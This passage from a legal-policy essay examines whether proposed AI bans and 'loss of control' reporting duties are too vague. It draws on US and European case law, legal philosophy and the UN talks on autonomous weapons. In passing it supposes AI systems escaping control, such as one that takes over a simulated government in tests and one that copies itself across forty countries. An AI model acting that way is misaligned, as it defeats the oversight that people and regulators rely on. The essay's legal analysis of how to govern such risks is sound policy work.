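A judge applying those words had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate how risky it was, and wasn't allowed to consider what Johnson had actually done with the shotgun. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, used extortion to show how arbitrary this was. One judge might imagine a man threatening a victim with violence face to face, while another might imagine a letter threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret. The judge then had to decide whether the imagined risk was "serious", and the four listed crimes didn't help because their risks differ so much. The Supreme Court had tried to explain the clause in four cases between 2007 and 2011 before it gave up and struck the clause down in *Johnson*.

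The combination made the law too vague, because judges had to apply an uncertain standard to an imagined version of the crime. Scalia had no general objection to phrases such as "substantial risk", which appear in dozens of criminal laws, as long as juries apply them to what a defendant actually did. If a man fires a gun in a crowded bar, jurors may disagree about whether the risk was substantial, but they can find out how many people were there and where he aimed.

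*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) applied the same reasoning to deportation. James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident, had two California burglary convictions. The government tried to deport him under a law covering any felony that "by its nature" involves a substantial risk of physical force. That law had no confusing list of examples, but it still required judges to imagine an ordinary burglary, and the Court struck it down by five votes to four.

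The Court struck down both clauses even though some cases were easy to decide. In *Johnson*, Scalia cited a law against "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices that the Court had struck down in 1921. Charging $1,000 for a pound of sugar would surely have been unreasonable, but grocers still couldn't tell where the line was.

### A ban with twenty years in prison

Sanders and Casar would punish anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent their ban on ASI with up to 20 years in prison, which they compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But the ASI offence would be harder to prove. A physicist can tell a jury whether a device is a nuclear weapon. To decide whether an AI system could disempower humanity, jurors would have to imagine what it would do if released into the world and settle what both "could" and "humanity" mean. A defence lawyer would argue that, as in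 *Johnson*, the law applies an uncertain standard to an imaginary event.

The comparison is good but not exact, because the judges in *Johnson* had to ignore the facts of the defendant's own crime, whereas prosecutors enforcing the ban could present test results from the defendant's own system. If the system had repeatedly taken over a simulated government, much of the case would rest on evidence of what it did. The vagueness argument is stronger if the charge is attempt, because the jury would have to imagine both the finished system and what it might do.

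Proof of intention would help the prosecution. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), a company faced prosecution after its truck exploded in a tunnel. A regulation required drivers carrying explosives to avoid tunnels "so far as practicable, and, where feasible". The Supreme Court upheld this wording, partly because the prosecution had to prove a knowing violation. The Court also thought it fair for people who deliberately go very close to a forbidden area to bear the risk of crossing into it. An engineer who wrote to colleagues that they were building a machine to overthrow governments would get little sympathy from a court. But proof of intention doesn't help much when what the person intended to build is vaguely defined. An engineer who only wanted to build the best possible research assistant might sincerely not know whether it would count as ASI.

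A court could also narrow the ban instead of striking it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court restricted a vague fraud law to bribes and kickbacks, which had always been its central cases. A judge might similarly limit the ban to systems that could take control of the whole world. The law would then be valid but would not cover many of the systems its sponsors worry about.

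Congress could avoid most of this by making it a crime to train a model above a computing limit without a licence. The unlicensed training would have to be the offence itself, because Congress couldn't safely use the presumption in MIRI's treaty that anyone who exceeds the limits is trying to build ASI. The prosecution has to prove every element of a crime, including intention. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of what they do.

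### Reporting duties and civil penalties

American courts tolerate more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in those with criminal ones. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged a local rule that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule. It said that businesses can be expected to read the rules that govern them and can ask officials about doubtful cases, and that a mistake matters less when the penalty is only civil.

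This reasoning applies well to the duty to report a loss of control under SB 53. The law doesn't define the phrase, but a frontier developer has lawyers, and they would be judging something that has already happened. In the warehouse case, a court would apply the vague wording to ninety seconds of recorded events and a broken arm. The developer can also remove nearly all its legal risk by reporting when in doubt, whereas an engineer who is in doubt about the ASI ban can protect herself only by abandoning the project.

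SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk looks more like the clause in *Johnson*, because applying it means judging how likely an imagined disaster is, and the risk need only be "material". But errors in the plan that the law requires don't carry a prison sentence. If a legislature reused the definition in a criminal law, the definition would be much more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge.

Calling a penalty civil doesn't always protect it from a vagueness challenge. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), broadcasters challenged the FCC's findings that brief swearing and nudity on television were indecent. One group of stations had been fined about $1.2 million. The Court set the findings aside because the FCC had adopted its stricter policy only after the broadcasts. A developer could make a similar complaint if an agency announced in March that ignoring one stop command was a loss of control, then fined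 the developer for not reporting such an incident in January. The complaint would be stronger under the FRONTIER Act, whose penalties grow with each day of delay, than under a law with small fixed fines.

In *Dimaya*, Justice Neil Gorsuch went further and questioned whether courts should give civil laws any leniency, since many civil penalties are harsher than criminal ones. No other justice joined that part of his opinion, but he cast the fifth vote needed for the majority.

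### What Europeans have to be able to foresee

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states including the United Kingdom, forbids punishment for anything that wasn't a crime when the person did it. The European Court of Human Rights interprets this as also requiring criminal laws to be foreseeable. In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), a case about press freedom, the Court explained that people must be able to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, if necessary with legal advice. It did not demand certainty, because complete certainty would make laws too rigid to keep up with events.

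The Court expects more of professionals. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager had been convicted of selling medicines without being a pharmacist. French courts had disagreed about whether one of the products, vitamin C, was a medicine. The Court still let the conviction stand, because a manager who took proper advice should have realised that he ran a real risk of prosecution. An AI developer would be held to at least the same standard of care.

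But a supermarket manager could consult earlier French judgments, while an ASI developer would have none to consult because nobody has been tried for developing ASI. *Vasiliauskas v. Lithuania* (2015) shows how a lack of earlier judgments can matter. A former Soviet security officer had taken part in killing two Lithuanian partisans in 1953, and in 2004 a Lithuanian court convicted him of genocide, treating the partisans as a significant part of the nation. By nine votes to eight, the European Court held that he couldn't have foreseen this in 1953. International courts didn't work out what destroying a group "in part" meant until decades later. The first developer prosecuted for endangering "humanity" could make the same argument if no court had yet explained that collective term.

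English judges have nevertheless accepted some very loosely defined offences. Manslaughter by gross negligence carries a maximum of life imprisonment, and the jury has to decide whether the defendant's negligence was bad enough to be criminal. In *R v Misra* (2004), two doctors convicted after a patient died of an infection argued that this test was circular, but the Court of Appeal rejected their argument. ControlAI's British ban, which also carries a life sentence, might survive a challenge for similar reasons, although jurors know much more about what to expect from a doctor than about what might damage national security. A British court couldn't strike the ban down in any case. It would have to interpret the Act compatibly with the Convention if possible, and otherwise could only declare the two incompatible and leave Parliament to respond.

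European law also gives less weight to whether a penalty is labelled civil. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights treated a €6 million competition fine as criminal when applying the right to a fair trial. Fines under the EU AI Act for developers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so a developer could well demand the same protection.

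### The case for vague laws

Timothy Endicott, a legal philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Value of Vagueness* (2011) that a vague law can be better than a precise one, because precise laws can be arbitrary too. English law makes it a crime to neglect a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering. If Parliament had instead fixed how many minutes a parent may leave a child alone at each age, a careful parent who was delayed by a minute would be guilty, while one who left a child beside an open fire for slightly less than the limit would not. A definition of loss of control that set a sixty-second limit on shutdown would be arbitrary in the same way.

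Jeremy Waldron argues in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011) that a vague law can still guide people. In his example, a law requiring a reasonable speed guides drivers by making them think about the conditions and choose accordingly. A law requiring "effective" control over an AI system might likewise make developers think about dangers that legislators had not foreseen.

In an earlier article, *Torture and Positive Law* (2005), Waldron also questioned whether people are always entitled to a precise line. A taxpayer may reasonably want to know exactly how much he can deduct, but a husband isn't entitled to know exactly how hard he may push his wife, because he shouldn't be pushing her at all. A supporter of an ASI ban could say the same of a company that wants to know how close it may come to building a system that can overthrow governments.

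This last argument is weaker for AI than for torture. No one has a good reason to be slightly cruel to a prisoner, but developers have many good reasons to build a more capable model, such as finding drugs or checking software for faults. The same improvements may bring the model closer to the line, so honest developers have a legitimate interest in knowing where it is.

A more serious reply to both philosophers is that a vague standard guides people well when they share some experience of applying it. Drivers know what careful driving looks like because they have seen thousands of other drivers, and parents know roughly what children need. Nobody has that kind of experience with a system that might escape human control. A developer told to keep "meaningful" control has little to go on except its own opinion, and an official who dislikes the developer can easily form a different one. The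 standard would become more useful as regulators published decisions and engineers agreed on good practice, which is a reason to use it first in reporting laws, where mistakes do less harm.

Roy Sorensen makes a more philosophical objection in *Vagueness Has No Function in Law* (2001), arguing that people credit vagueness with benefits that come from something else. On this view, the neglect law works well because it is general and lets a court consider all the circumstances, while its borderline cases help nobody. Sorensen may be right, but a drafter can rarely get the flexibility without the borderline cases, because evaluative words bring both.

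### How treaties are read

The central rule of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) is that tribunals must interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose (quoted in Kgomosotho, 2025, *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*). The context includes the preamble and annexes. Tribunals also consider later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and consistent practice that shows such agreement. If the meaning is still unclear, they can look at the negotiating records.

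For a treaty against ASI, these sources could support different readings. The ordinary meaning of "the destruction of humanity" may cover only the death of everyone, while the treaty's purpose of preventing a global disaster favours a wider reading. A tribunal would weigh them together, and no formula determines the result.

Kgomosotho, writing for a commission on military AI set up by the Dutch government, thinks the Vienna rules leave only limited room for a treaty's meaning to change over time, because states are bound by what they consented to. The International Court of Justice has been more flexible with general terms. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate the San Juan river for purposes of "commerce". Nicaragua argued that this meant only trade in goods, but in 2009 the Court held that it also covered carrying tourists, because states that choose a general term for a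 treaty of unlimited duration must usually expect its meaning to develop. "Control" is just as general, so a government that didn't want its obligations to grow with the technology would have to define the word.

Many arms control treaties give no court automatic power over disputes, so often no tribunal rules on what a vague article requires. Each government decides for itself, and the others protest if they disagree. This makes vague wording attractive to negotiators, because two governments can sign the same sentence and each tell its own parliament that it won. But they have only postponed the disagreement, and that is dangerous if the treaty lets one party punish another for a breach.

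### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

Governments have argued over the word "control" for more than a decade in talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

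Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, arguing that a person should have such control over every individual attack. Kgomosotho describes how the phrase spread from a few campaigners to become central to debates on military AI, with UN bodies and many states adopting it and others sharply rejecting it. It became popular partly because it was vague. It excluded cases where a soldier simply presses a button whenever a light comes on, but left open how much more he had to do.

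The United States disliked the phrase "meaningful human control" from early on. Its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American diplomats argued in 2018 that the important thing was for weapons to carry out their commanders' intentions. A soldier firing a rifle controls it directly and may still hit a bystander, while a guided missile that steers itself may hit exactly what the commander chose. This is a good objection to treating control as valuable in itself, but it doesn't address weapons whose behaviour the commander can't anticipate, because nobody knows whether those weapons will carry out her intentions.

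Russia takes a different position. It accepts that human control matters but told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that states should choose the "specific forms and methods", according to an automatic transcript on the page for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. ThePrint reported in March that both governments also say existing law is enough. Supporters of new rules reply that existing law places duties on people and states, not machines, and may leave nobody responsible for what a machine does.

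A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 looking for wording that all of them could accept.

| Date | Wording | How drafters tried to specify it |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | "meaningful human control" | Over each individual attack |
| July 2024 | "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" | Merely nominal human input doesn't count |
| December 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks |
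| September 2026 | "control and human judgement" | Operational measures, without the earlier references to predictability and reliability |

Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) treated "context-appropriate" control as equivalent to "meaningful" control and welcomed the exclusion of nominal input because it would protect against loopholes. "Context-appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", but some governments found it easier to accept because it implies that a missile defence system on a ship may need less supervision than a drone over a town.

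The limits in the third row, from the *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), were the most useful step. Suppose a commander launches a drone that may attack only radar vehicles, inside a square five kilometres wide, for thirty minutes and no more than twice. Lawyers can still argue about whether this is enough control, but they are arguing about four facts rather than the word "meaningful". In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch also thought that the content mattered more than the label. It mainly objected that the draft required control without clearly prohibiting weapons that lack it.

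The same draft moved the requirement from the part about existing law to the part about special duties for autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The move matters because a government that accepts control as part of existing law is already bound by it, while a special duty binds nobody until states adopt it in a binding form.

### The last week of drafting

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had praised a summer draft that required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The report that the group adopted in early September did not include those words. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blamed Russia, the United States and other states for removing them, along with references to design, development and ethics. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous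 weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States had wanted flexibility about how people exercise judgement.

Negotiators also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". "Human" naturally covers both nouns in the old phrase but might cover only "judgement" in the new one, so that a computer could supply the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because, it said, the text makes clear elsewhere that people exercise the control. A tribunal following the Vienna Convention would probably agree, since it would have to read the phrase in context.

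Governments clearly had future interpreters in mind. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out an agreed understanding of how the report describes an autonomous weapon. He said the description depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered and rejected proposals to base it on the system's purpose. Türkiye then put on record its own understanding that references to control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control throughout a weapon's use. Both statements are in a United Nations transcript of the session. If the wording ends up in a treaty, a tribunal could consult them as negotiating records, but the chair's statement should count for more because he was speaking for the group.

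Using capability as the test again raises the difficulty of interpreting the word "can". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari considers a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which excluded the station because the battery can fire without it. The final text refers to components "operating together". Sari thinks that, read literally, this could include a sensor merely because it is capable of helping to find a target, and that states might then have to review its legality as part of a weapon. The chair said the new words meant the same as the old ones but avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. Such an assurance can secure agreement, but later negotiators will still have to settle the difference.

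### "Develop", not "negotiate"

The expert group's report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026. In October, 163 states had voted at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution that, according to the Red Cross, called for negotiations. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries wanted a draft protocol in 2027, while the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee suggested 2028.

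The conference agreed to neither. After a night of argument over a few words, as InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported, it ended early on Saturday morning with a mandate for two more years of work. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explained. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", but a non-binding text also remains possible.

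States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, without the objectors, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties have clear prohibitions, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. They may also stay out of a treaty with more precise wording on control.

### Control over an attack and control over a system

The weapons talks are weaker evidence about loss of control than their use of the word "control" suggests. They concern the control a person must keep over a particular use of force, while the AI laws and bills mostly concern people losing control of a system, whatever it is used for.

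A definition based on shutdown and the weapons drafts can lead to different results for the same system. Suppose the drone with the thirty-minute limit has no radio link, so nobody can recall it after launch. Under a definition based on shutdown, its commander loses control at launch. Under the weapons drafts, she may have kept enough control by choosing the target type, the area and the time in advance. The model that copied itself across forty countries is plainly out of control, but the weapons drafts don't apply to it if it never attacks anyone.

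The talks show that governments can sometimes agree on limits when they can't agree on an adjective. An AI treaty could likewise limit, for example, how long a system may run without a human check, which computers it may reach and how many copies of itself it may start. But choosing the figures would be harder. A military lawyer judging the drone's thirty minutes can ask whether civilians might enter the area in that time, because the law of war already requires commanders to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Someone setting the equivalent limit for an AI agent at a bank has no established body of law specifying what the limit should protect.
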